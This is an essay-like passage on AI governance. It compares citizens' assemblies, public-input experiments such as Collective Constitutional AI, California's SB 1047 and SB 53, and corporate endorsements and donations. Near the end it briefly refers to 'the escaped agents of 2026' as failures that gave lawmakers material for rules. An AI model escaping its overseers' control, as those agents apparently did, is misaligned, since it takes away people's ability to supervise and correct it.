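During the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the nonprofit Connected by Data convened a People's Panel of 11 randomly selected people. They attended public events held alongside the summit and recommended, among other things, a global AI body that included citizens. Governments and companies did not have to respond to the recommendations.

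A Taiwanese assembly had more effect. In March 2024, the government brought together about 450 people online to discuss AI-generated scam advertisements, many of which imitated famous people. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share responsibility for losses. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included such duties. The assembly's recommendations were not binding, but its question was narrower than how fast companies should develop AI, and the government that asked it could draft a law.

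Developers have run exercises of their own. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process:

1. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.
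2. The researchers kept the statements that had broad support and left out those that divided people.
3. They turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list.
4. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. This suggests that developers can use public input without making a model less capable. The experiment is weaker evidence about hard choices because the researchers set aside the statements on which people disagreed.

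Anthropic was free to ignore the result. In 2024, it used the research to add one principle, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. In 2025, it compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules, but, like Anthropic, it decided which changes to accept.

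These companies asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release a model, how much risk to accept or how fast to train the next one. Following the results of an exercise on those questions would cost a developer more. A company could commit to the results in advance, for example by promising its investors and the public not to release a model that exceeds a risk limit set by an assembly. But it could withdraw that promise later unless a contract or law prevented it.

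### Have private levers done better?

The same pressures that weaken laws also weaken private restraint. The industry openly spent money to oppose SB 1047, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years before competition wore it down, without anyone having to campaign against it. SB 53 requires less, but it applies to every large frontier developer, and no company can cancel it by rewriting its own policy.

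Private parties can move much faster than legislatures. OpenAI paused part of its training within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. California took almost two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to bring SB 53 into force. If dangerous capabilities arrive within months, a law on that timetable may come too late. Legislatures can act faster when they have already prepared the rules, which is one reason to pass a general law before an emergency.

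Low public attention weakens pressure from customers as well as voters. Few people in either role would follow an argument about the quality of a biological risk test. A legislature can at least assign someone to follow the issue every year, even after the public loses interest.

A government hostile to restraint can damage both private and democratic levers. The administration that opposed Utah's bill also punished Anthropic for limiting what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Federalism gave the state laws some protection, because Congress would not override them and the president could not do so alone. A company with one very large customer or regulator has less protection, though Colorado's retreat shows that states can also back down.

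So far, SB 53 is good evidence that elected representatives can force disclosure despite industry opposition, but it gives little reason to think they can slow a developer down. The law has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has measured whether it made any model safer. The evidence here doesn't prove that democratic levers prevent disasters.

### How companies and donors can help the public decide

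Private action can make a law easier to pass. When several developers already publish safety plans, opponents of a law requiring them can't claim that compliance is impossible. SB 53 required what leading companies had already started doing voluntarily. But companies can also shape the law by starting with precautions they find cheap.

Disclosure also helps lawmakers. METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's development gave Congress evidence for the debate about pacing, and the escaped agents of 2026 gave lawmakers specific failures to write rules about. But when no law requires disclosure, companies choose what to reveal, and lawmakers will learn most about the companies that are most open. Saxena reported in September that Representative Sam Liccardo saw support for disclosure and outside audits from both large developers and safety advocates, so these may be the easiest duties to make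 compulsory.

Companies can also support a law that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, which made it harder for opponents to say that no developer could accept the bill. An endorsement means more when the law would burden the company, because a developer that already meets a standard may support it mainly because its rivals don't meet it.

Campaign donations are harder to defend as help for democracy, even when they support stricter rules. Anthropic gave Public First about $40 million, roughly five hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and voters could not give on that scale. If developers on both sides fund the campaigns, candidates may come to represent one group of AI companies against another. A company can instead give legislators its test results, let independent experts check those results, and publish the amendments it asks for. Anthropic's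 letter on SB 1047 let outsiders see which parts of the bill the company wanted to weaken and argue against those changes.
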